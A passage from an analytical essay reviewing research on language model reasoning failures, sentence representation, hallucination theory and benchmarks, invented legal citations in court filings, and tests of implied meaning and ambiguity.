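| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
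| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate solutions from their training text. The second column is poor evidence for this in the strongest models. GPT-4o solved the new versions as often as the originals, as we would expect from a system that knows how to do the sum. The third column fits the suggestion for the small models but hardly at all for o1-preview. Training didn't easily close the gap for the small model Phi-3.5, however. After training on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it got slightly better at those but worse at problems with two. This resembles the trouble that Lake and Baroni's network had with longer outputs.

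The drops in the last column are the serious ones, since every model lost at least 15 points. One excuse is that school problems rarely contain useless information, so a clause about small kiwis looks like a hint to use it. Some children would probably subtract the five small kiwis too. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the scores of a pupil with real understanding would not vary so much when only the names change, but they didn't test any pupils.

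That excuse doesn't explain all the mistakes. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291. The strongest model, o1-preview, subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's price. Several models still made mistakes when given eight worked versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

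### Larger numbers and newer models

Researchers disagree about whether the small drops in the second column are statistically significant. Gemma2-27b fell from 92% to 88.3%, but a score of 92% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a drop of 3.7 points could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and found significant drops for nearly all the models. They concede that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of one group of critics.

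Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the original models. Because 50 versions of the kiwi problem are not independent, their analysis gave each of the 100 templates its own level of difficulty. Only eight of the 20 models then showed a significant change. For five of those eight, the change was not significant with any of four other prompt formats.

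They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the old ones, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the range similar. They measured the load of a problem by adding up the logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A problem with the numbers 44 and 58 has a load of about 3.4, and adding a zero to each number raises it to 5.4. Half of the remaining cases were no longer statistically significant after accounting for load. Some models had therefore lost points on arithmetic with bigger numbers, which is a weakness but has little to do with whether they can follow a familiar problem in a new form.

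This is a good reason to stop citing the second column as proof that models can't reason. But a test based on 100 problems will miss many real drops of a few points, so the result doesn't settle the question. Długosz and colleagues also didn't test the OpenAI models or problems with the irrelevant clause, so their results don't contradict GPT-4o's fall from 95% to 63%.

Results on newer tests are mixed and depend on the size of the model. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three small open models still did worse on the altered problems than on the originals. One, Llama-3.1-8B, initially got 52.9% of the altered problems right, then 70.7% after training on full worked solutions, and 79.6% after training that concentrated on how the quantities in a problem relate. The gain is large, but it came from training aimed at this weakness.

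*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) rephrased and reformatted the same 100 problems, placed them in long text and added distractions. GPT-4o-mini collapsed when given distractions or long text, but the stronger models did not. They also handled most of the rephrasing and reformatting. So a weakness that looked general in 2023 and 2024 now seems to depend on the model. However, the distractions are closer to those in an older test that inserts unrelated sentences, which are easier to ignore than a remark about the size of the kiwis the solver has to count. The results on impossible requests, such as filling up an electric car at a petrol station, suggest that models of 2026 can still be misled by details that look relevant.

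### Who did what to whom

Word problems mix language with arithmetic. Distinguishing "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" requires no arithmetic, and two groups have looked for this distinction inside the models. A transformer represents a sentence as long lists of numbers, and researchers can calculate how similar the lists for two sentences are. A program that averaged the lists for "John", "loves" and "Mary" would get the same result for both sentences, so it could not tell who loves whom.

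Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared each of 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that means the same ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that swaps the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). People's ratings of similarity depended on the roles. In all four models, the overall representations mainly reflected grammatical form, so the original sentence was closer to the active sentence with the opposite meaning than to the passive one with the same meaning.

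However, certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which other words to draw on, tracked who did what regardless of the grammar. Denning and colleagues conclude that the models can extract the roles, but that the roles influence the models' representations less than they influence human judgements. The models were old or small (the newest were Llama 2 and Persimmon, from 2023), and none had received the instruction training that chatbots get.

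Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) compared language models with human brains in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. (This is James Fodor of the University of Melbourne, not the Jerry Fodor of 1988.) Thirty people lay in a powerful brain scanner and read 108 sentences, one at a time and four times each. The sentences came in six sets of 18, and those within a set shared much of their vocabulary. One set includes "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

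The analysis has three steps. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the brain activity was. They did the same with each model's representations. Then they checked whether the pairs that were most alike in the brain were also the most alike in the model. Across all 5,778 pairs the models did reasonably well, because most pairs are about different things and the words alone separate them. The harder test was the 918 pairs from within a set, which include the swapped roles along with other changes. About 500 other people rated the similarity of the sentences directly. The table shows the correlations for the 918 pairs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none:

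| Method | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the words, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Diagram of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate slot for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | – | 0.838 |

The transformers did better than the method that ignores word order, but they still treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The method with separate slots for the doer, the thing affected and so on matched the brain best, roughly as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

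As Fodor and colleagues say themselves, this is evidence about how models represent sentences, not about what they can do. The last row of the table shows that GPT-4 handled these sentences well when asked about them, and its ratings were closer to people's than those of any other method. The winning method also relied on GPT-4 to sort the words of each sentence into the slots, so a transformer supplied the information that transformers supposedly represent badly.

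The brain data are hard to interpret too. Even the best correlation is tiny, partly because scans are noisy. The ratings from the 500 people had almost no correlation with brain activity, less than the slot method had, so a poor match with the scans doesn't show that a model misunderstood the sentences. The researchers think the two tasks may have been too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. A reviewer of *When word order matters*, the version published in the journal eLife in 2025, objected that this kind of analysis doesn't reveal what a model encodes, and that a model could match the brain for reasons such as sentence length. The final version controls for length and finds the same pattern.

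Most of the eight transformers in the study were research models designed to represent sentences. The others were an older OpenAI product of the same kind and the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The news site Infobae, however, reported the study as a finding about the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It is not known how a current reasoning model represents the cameraman and the director.

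### A model that draws sentence diagrams

If representations are a poor guide to ability, we can ask a model to show the structure of a sentence explicitly. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023, revised in 2025 to include o1-preview) asked four models to analyze language as a linguist would. The researchers wrote 90 new sentences and invented 30 small languages so that the models could not copy answers from a textbook.

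"Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. The model had to draw a tree diagram for each reading, showing which words belong together. "Her cast" is a unit in the first tree, and "cast out" is a unit in the second. Another task was to show that "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" belongs with "arrive", at the other end of the sentence.

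Recursion means putting a phrase inside another phrase of the same type. "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented" has one clause in the middle of another. People find such sentences very hard and almost never write them, so a model's training data can't contain many. The model o1-preview drew the structure correctly. When asked to add another layer, it wrote "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". This sentence is awkward but grammatical, and the roles change correctly, since the prose is now by a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired.

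Each invented language was a list of 40 words that followed a hidden sound rule. One list included *affo*, *pozzija* and *amessi*, and o1-preview correctly identified the rule that consonants such as f, z and s double between two vowels. GPT-4's answer was that they double before unstressed vowels, although the list contained no information about stress.

Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers, and the majority decided. The table shows how many of 30 were correct on the hardest part of each task:

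| Task | o1-preview | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 19 | 10 or fewer |
| Tree for a recursive sentence | 26 | about 11 |
| Tree for a sentence with a moved word | 28 | 6 to 8 |
| Where a sound rule applies | 19 | 4 or fewer |

We can't tell whether o1-preview's score of 19 out of 30 is good, or how it compares with a graduate student's, because the graduate students marked the answers but didn't attempt the problems themselves. Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 may be the first language model that can analyse language as well as use it. Two of them had already called GPT-4 the first such model in *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (Dąbkowski and Beguš, 2023), and GPT-4 then failed most of the harder tasks in the table.

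The gap between o1-preview and the others is still too large to dismiss. To draw a tree for a new sentence, a model has to apply known categories to a new combination of words, which is the ability in dispute. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained o1 to find sound rules in invented languages, so its results on that task are better evidence for the general-method version than the SCAN sequel is. Beguš and colleagues suspect that the written-out reasoning made the difference, but they can't be sure because o1 differs from GPT-4 in other ways.

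The same model, o1-preview, used last year's prices to calculate Liam's bill. It handled sentences that most human readers fail to understand, but got more than a fifth of school problems wrong when they included an irrelevant clause. It could combine familiar parts, but not reliably, and either result alone would be misleading.

### A catalogue of failures

In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) collect hundreds of findings like these into what they call the first comprehensive survey of the subject. They sort the failures by type of reasoning (intuitive, formal or physical) and by type of failure: those that come from the design of the models and show up everywhere, those limited to one field, and those where a model passes a test but fails when the wording changes slightly. The survey includes distraction by irrelevant information.

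The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, welcomed the survey as confirmation of what he has argued since 2012. He thinks it shows that the latest systems, including those sold as reasoning models, still have major problems everywhere the researchers looked, despite close to a trillion dollars in spending. He thinks the industry should turn to alternatives to large language models. He discloses that Goodman once worked with him at a start-up.

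The survey supports part of this. Its long list of independent findings makes it very unlikely that the failures are a few unlucky examples, and the 2026 errand and translation examples show that newer models have failures of their own. But at least some of the evidence does not come from the "latest" models. The newest models named in the survey's discussion of theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want) are GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024. That discussion also reports clear progress, since GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests and the newer models solve many of them, though small changes to the tests can still make them fail.

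A bigger difficulty is that a catalogue of failures doesn't show how often they happen or whether they are becoming rarer. Song and colleagues write that research in this area usually starts with a simple test that exposes a glaring failure and then confirms it on a larger scale. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but tests that models pass are unlikely to be listed. Suppose a survey lists 200 kinds of failure, each of which spoils 30% of the relevant answers, and the next generation of models cuts this to 3%. All 200 entries would still be true, and the list would grow if anyone found a new one. Some entries also describe biases that people share, such as giving too much weight to the first number they hear, so they don't distinguish models from humans.

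Marcus's case for a different method is much weaker if the failures are becoming rarer. Between May and September 2024, OpenAI's best score on problems with an irrelevant clause rose from 63% with GPT-4o to 77% with o1-preview, but a catalogue of failures lists both results as the same failure.

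## False statements presented as fact

Hallucinations are probably the best-known failure of language models, and several organisations now measure how often they happen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which Adam Kalai, who works at OpenAI, asked the freely available model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

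### Why a text predictor invents birthdays

Training text contains many sentences like "she was born on 4 May". A model learns from them that a date follows "born on", and it also learns Albert Einstein's birthday, which appears on thousands of pages. For an obscure person there is no pattern to learn, because a name gives no clue to a birthday. The model still has to assign probabilities to the next words. Writers rarely state that they don't know when someone was born, so most of the probability goes to dates, and the program that produces the text picks one.

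Legal citations have the same weakness. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court decisions about hallucinations, pointed out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that citations always follow the same format. A model can therefore fill it in with two plausible parties, a court and a year. No lawyer knows every past case, so a lawyer has to look up the citation to find out whether the case exists.

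Models also make false statements for reasons other than missing knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The same difficulty with letters affects wordplay in quiz clues. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### A proof that no model can be right about everything

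In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no amount of training can eliminate hallucinations. They treat a model as a computable function, a procedure that a computer can run and that always finishes with an output. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, that some computable function gives it, and that the model learns only from examples of questions with their correct answers. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it still gets at least one question wrong however long it trains.

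The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write down every model and every question, and then construct a truth that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
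| Model B | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | no | no | no |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The list can be infinite and can include each model at every stage of its training, so every listed model is wrong about at least one question. A variation of this construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

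The proof is sound, but we can learn very little from it about how often a real model errs. The truth in the bottom row was chosen only to contradict the models, and nobody has shown that the facts of chemistry or case law are arranged in this way. A model could also make infinitely many errors without any user ever seeing one, for example if it answered every question of up to a million words correctly and every longer one incorrectly.

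*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That conclusion doesn't follow, for the same reason as before. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the impossibility result, in which a question may have several acceptable answers. It then argues that enough good training data can make the probability of encountering a question that causes a hallucination arbitrarily small. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which concerns how many such questions there are rather than how often they come up.

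Xu and colleagues also discuss real tasks that a model doesn't have enough computing time to finish. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. There are about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) such strings of 50 letters, so no current model can list them all. But a model could say that the list is too long, which is true and helpful. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. They also say that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources, such as a search engine.

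### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues do give a rate, for what they call base models, before any training to follow instructions. Their method turns the model into a judge of statements. Suppose it sees a mixture of true statements and random false ones, half of each, and accepts a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. The theorem links the model's mistakes as a judge to its mistakes as a writer:

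error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses to a question, and E is the number of wrong ones. For birthdays, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's own output to which it assigns high probability and the same share for real text. If the model has no information about a group of people, it will be wrong at least half the time when judging whether a birthday given for one of them is correct. Twice one half is one, so nearly every birthday it writes for them will be wrong.

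A second theorem covers a mixture of famous and obscure people. Let N be the number of statements in the training text, and s the share of them that concern a person who appears only once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The conditions are strict. The right answers must be random and unrelated to each other, there must be only one way to write each answer, the training text must contain no errors, and the questions must be about the same mix of people as the training text.

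Suppose the text contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people who appear once. Then s is 0.20, 2/E is about 0.005 and the third term is about 0.015, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. The third term shrinks slowly as the number of statements grows. With 10,000 statements it would be about 0.9, and the theorem would give no useful bound. The same theorem shows that a suitable training method with δ = 0 could keep errors to about 20%, so the bound for a calibrated model is close to the best achievable.

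The share of facts that appear only once in a collection indicates how much the collection is missing. If a fifth of the statements concern people mentioned only once, roughly a fifth of future questions will probably concern people the model has never encountered. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed, and Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied it to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer theorem allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer.

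That addition also shows how a model can escape the bound. A model that gives every birthday in its training data and otherwise answers "I don't know" makes no errors. But it declines in cases where real text would have given a date, so δ rises to about 0.20 and cancels the 18%. Kalai and colleagues describe a simpler example, a program that uses a question-and-answer table and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their program would have little practical use, though, and a language model has no list of the people in its training data. It has to estimate whether it has learned the answer, and that estimate can be wrong.

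### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train base models further before release, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist after this training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use this scoring.

Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer the 40 it doesn't know, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 70 and makes 30 false statements. A developer who wants to lead the rankings will prefer a model that guesses.

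Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error and to state t in the instructions. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering and zero for declining. The first figure is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. With a penalty of one point, the guesser in the example above falls from 70 to 40, while the model that declined stays at 60.

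Some school examinations have penalised wrong answers for decades, and the idea isn't new in research on hallucinations either. The OpenAI paper's new proposal is that the main benchmarks for programming and science adopt these penalties, because a model that does well on a separate honesty test can still score worse than its rivals on everything else. The paper also shifts some of the blame for hallucinations from AI companies to benchmark scoring. Developers choose what to reward in training, and they can penalise errors even if the public benchmarks don't change.

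### How often the newest models are wrong

A test of factual knowledge has to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini would be slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

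Those results are from 2025. The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer from memory. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a wrong answer again loses one point. At the launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score had risen to 33 in the spring 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and to 44 in the September edition. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October with the easiest questions removed, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54.

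The company also publishes an easily misunderstood "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not right, including refusals. The next table uses the published scores to calculate the share of all questions that each model got wrong. "Neither" covers refusals and partly correct answers, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

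| Model and edition | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | "Hallucination rate" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

GPT-5.5's rate of 86% means that when the model didn't know the answer, it usually gave one anyway, not that it was nearly always wrong. Similarly, a low rate doesn't mean that a model is usually right. The lowest rate in the September edition, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

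For every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also 17 more wrong ones, making over four times as many errors in total. Users who want leads to follow up will prefer Fable 5.1, while those who can't check the answers will prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. Developers were already making different choices at the launch, when Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's position to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mostly to accuracy.

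Contamination doesn't seem to explain the scores. The company publishes only some of the questions, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was 0.2 points. If models had memorised the public questions, they should have scored noticeably higher on those.

Developers' own error rates can differ widely from those found by outside testers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that about 5% of the model's answers contained a major factual error when the model reasoned first. Three months later, the same model had a hallucination rate of more than 84% on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark. OpenAI had used typical requests from ChatGPT users, let the model search the web, and calculated its rate as a share of all answers. Artificial Analysis used hard questions, allowed no search, and calculated its rate as a share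 of only the responses that weren't correct. Both figures can be correct, but a hospital couldn't use either to predict how often the model will be wrong about its patients.

### Search and supplied documents

A model can answer from relevant documents that a search program finds and adds to its input, so it doesn't need to remember facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations. They also note that if the search finds nothing useful, a model rewarded for guessing during training may guess, and that search doesn't help with tasks such as counting the letters in a word.

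Legal research is a good test because the documents exist and vendors have organised them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal tools with search still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The study tested products from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date, but the problem persists. In April 2026 a US appeals court warned that such tools still carry a risk of errors, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool sold by the owner of the legal database Westlaw.

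Even an ordinary internet search can produce false information. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a case that didn't exist. The case apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during her search, which she may have mistaken for a search result.

Models also make unsupported statements when summarising a supplied document, a task that should be easier still because the document contains everything they need. Vectara, a company that sells search software, has models summarise documents and uses another model to look for statements the document doesn't support. On its original, mostly short documents, the best models had unsupported statements in 1% or 2% of summaries. When Vectara switched to longer and more technical documents in late 2025, several leading reasoning models exceeded 10%. Testing also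 lags behind releases. CodingFleet (2026) listed ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, that Vectara had not yet tested on the new documents as of May.

The rate rose to 10% because the documents changed, so the rise doesn't mean that models got worse. It does suggest that low rates on short news articles are a poor guide to rates on long contracts. Artificial Analysis now applies a stricter rule to one of its legal benchmarks. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a serious statement that the source documents don't support.

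### Invented cases in court

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York in 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

A more recent New York case cost the client far more. The company Affable Avenue was defending itself in a trademark dispute, and in June 2025 its lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. Failla, in *Opinion and Order*, describes the brief as "peppered with false citations". Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts what followed:

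1. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief didn't exist. Others were real but came with quotations attributed to the wrong source.
2. She ordered Feldman to explain. His response appeared to be AI-generated too, and it contained another false citation.
3. While that matter was still open, he submitted a further brief with one more invented case.
4. Under oath in August, he said that he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself, although he could have used research tools at a bar library.
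5. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits of its defence.
6. In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the fake citations.

Failla wrote that she objected to a lawyer who kept filing without checking, not to the use of AI in legal research. When asked to account for it, the lawyer "chose to give many answers, only a few of which were true", she wrote in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). The case is better evidence about Feldman than about any model, but it also involved three rounds of AI review, and a reviewer that works from the same kind of memory as the writer may find an invented case just as plausible. The Straits Times reports a similar mistake in Louisiana, where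 a clerk noticed fabricated quotations in a draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them, and the brief he then filed contained seven false or distorted quotations.

Charlotin's database grew from about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 1,455 in mid-May 2026. The latest count, which Vaquill (2026) took from the database's page, is 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unproven. Not every entry involves a penalty, and the database excludes filings that nobody questioned.

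The count is a poor measure of how reliable the models are because it also depends on how many people use AI to write filings, how often they miss an invention, and how often a judge notices and writes about it. If use quadruples while the rate of inventions halves, the number of bad filings doubles, provided people check as carefully as before. Also, 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the program as "implied" or "unidentified", so they don't show whether the newest models are responsible.

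The growth may already have slowed. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and describes the problem as accelerating. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. The database grew by about five entries a day both before and after mid-May. Since more people were presumably using AI by then, the number of bad filings per user has probably fallen, but either better models or more frightened lawyers could explain that.

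### An inherent fault or a falling cost

Base models learn to produce likely text whether or not it is true, so sceptics are right that hallucination is inherent in that method. The rate can still fall. The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 13 to 54 in about a year, even though the later version of the benchmark left out the easiest questions. Part of the gain came from greater knowledge and part from some models declining to answer far more often. The greater knowledge fits the general-method version of the claim, since nobody can train a model separately for every obscure fact. The refusals are weaker support because developers can train for them directly.

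People who consider errors manageable can point to the customers who keep paying for these systems. Checking citations is also cheap. At ten minutes each, Feldman's 60 citations would have taken ten hours to check. That work would have cost $5,750 at $575 an hour, the rate the court allowed for the lawyer who caught him, which is a fraction of what he had to pay.

But the amount of checking doesn't fall when the error rate does. In the earlier example of a firm that uses a program to answer letters, the better program left far fewer drafts to replace but just as many to check. Rare errors are also harder to catch by sampling. Checking five of Feldman's 60 citations at random would have given a 75% chance of finding at least one of the 14 fakes. If only one citation had been fake, the chance would have been 8%. A lawyer with a much better model therefore still has to check every citation,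 but will be more tempted to skip the checks.

The work of checking a model's output also doesn't always fall on the person who saved time by using the model. In Affable's case, the opposing lawyer did the checking and then spent months trying to get paid for it. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. They have the most to gain from a free drafting program, but many have neither a subscription to a legal database nor the training to use one, so the other side and the judge end up checking for them.

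## Implied meaning, ambiguity and conversation

A model can get its facts right and still misunderstand the person it is talking to. A 2024 article in The Conversation discussed ChatGPT's trouble with idioms, metaphors, rhetorical questions and sarcasm. It treated this as an old "knowledge problem", because readers have to infer the meaning of such language from context.

The four items on that list differ in difficulty. Idioms are largely a matter of vocabulary. Anyone who has read "kick the bucket" often enough knows that it means dying, and the phrase appears thousands of times in a language model's training data. Sarcasm is harder because the same words can be sincere. "Yeah, right" can express agreement or contempt, depending on what came before and who is speaking. Pragmatics is the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words, and researchers have tested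 models on several parts of it.

### "I wore gloves"

Suppose someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and gets the reply "I wore gloves." The reply means no, although it doesn't mention fingerprints. The listener assumes that the speaker is trying to answer the question, knows that gloves prevent fingerprints, and draws the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

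Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges of this kind. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says that he has to work. The researchers added "which means no" to one copy of the exchange and "which means yes" to another. A model passed if it gave the first copy the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. (ChatGPT and GPT-4 didn't reveal their probabilities and had to answer yes or no.) The table shows the scores with no worked examples in the prompt and with five:

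| Model | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base model | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere 52B, base model | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| BlenderBot, trained on conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Cohere 52B, trained on instructions | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| ChatGPT | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Average person | 86.2 | – |

The two Cohere models differ only in their instruction training, which raised the score by ten points once the examples had made the format clear. BlenderBot's training on conversations didn't help at all. Instruction training covers many kinds of tasks, so an improvement on implicatures looks like the spillover that the general-method version of the claim predicts. But OpenAI and Cohere don't publish their training data, which could include exercises like these.

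GPT-4 reached 86.5% when Ruis and colleagues prompted it to reason in writing first. One exchange that models persistently got wrong was "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" followed by "You can't rely on it." The reply implies there is a bus. Given five examples, GPT-4 answered "no" for all six wordings of the prompt, but with written reasoning it got five of six right.

The models in that experiment are now outdated, and later ones have stayed close to the human score. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) tested implied meaning in Slovene, a language with about two million speakers. GPT-5 got 81% right with instructions in Slovene and 83% with instructions in English, while people got 85%. It lagged most on remarks in which the speaker implies something by saying too little or too much, as when a job reference praises only the candidate's punctuality. The researchers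 suggest that progress may have been slow, because GPT-4 had done about as well on a Korean test. This comparison is weak because the two tests differ in more than language, and neither model could improve much before reaching the human score.

Other experiments also show that the gap has mostly closed for this kind of test. GPT-4o beat the human score in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) when the prompt explained theories such as Grice's. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models match people's interpretations more closely.

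Reasoning may also cause models to miss implied meaning. "Some of the guests left" normally implies that others stayed, although it is logically true even if everyone left. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. A model that examines the sentence carefully can apparently end up rejecting an inference that ordinary readers draw without effort.

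### Two readings of one sentence

"I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a benchmark of such sentences. Each item pairs a sentence with a claim, in this case "The cat was not hit by a car," and the task is to decide whether the sentence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Here the sentence leaves the claim open if the speaker is worried and contradicts it if the speaker is breaking the news, so a reader who gives both answers must have noticed both meanings.

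About a third of the 1,645 items are ambiguous. For these, models had to reword the sentence once for each meaning and say how each version bears on the claim. Members of the public judged the results for 50 items. They accepted 32% of the attempts by GPT-4, the best model, and about 90% of the rewordings written for the benchmark.

That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because linguistics students wrote the human versions, with two students per item, and the researchers then revised and combined their work. An ordinary person working alone would probably score well below 90%. But some models also passed items by repeating the original sentence and adding a conclusion. "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" is ambiguous because following his dreams could be either the advice or his reason for ignoring it. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added "and therefore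 does follow his dreams" in one version and the opposite in the other, which is acceptable but doesn't locate the ambiguity.

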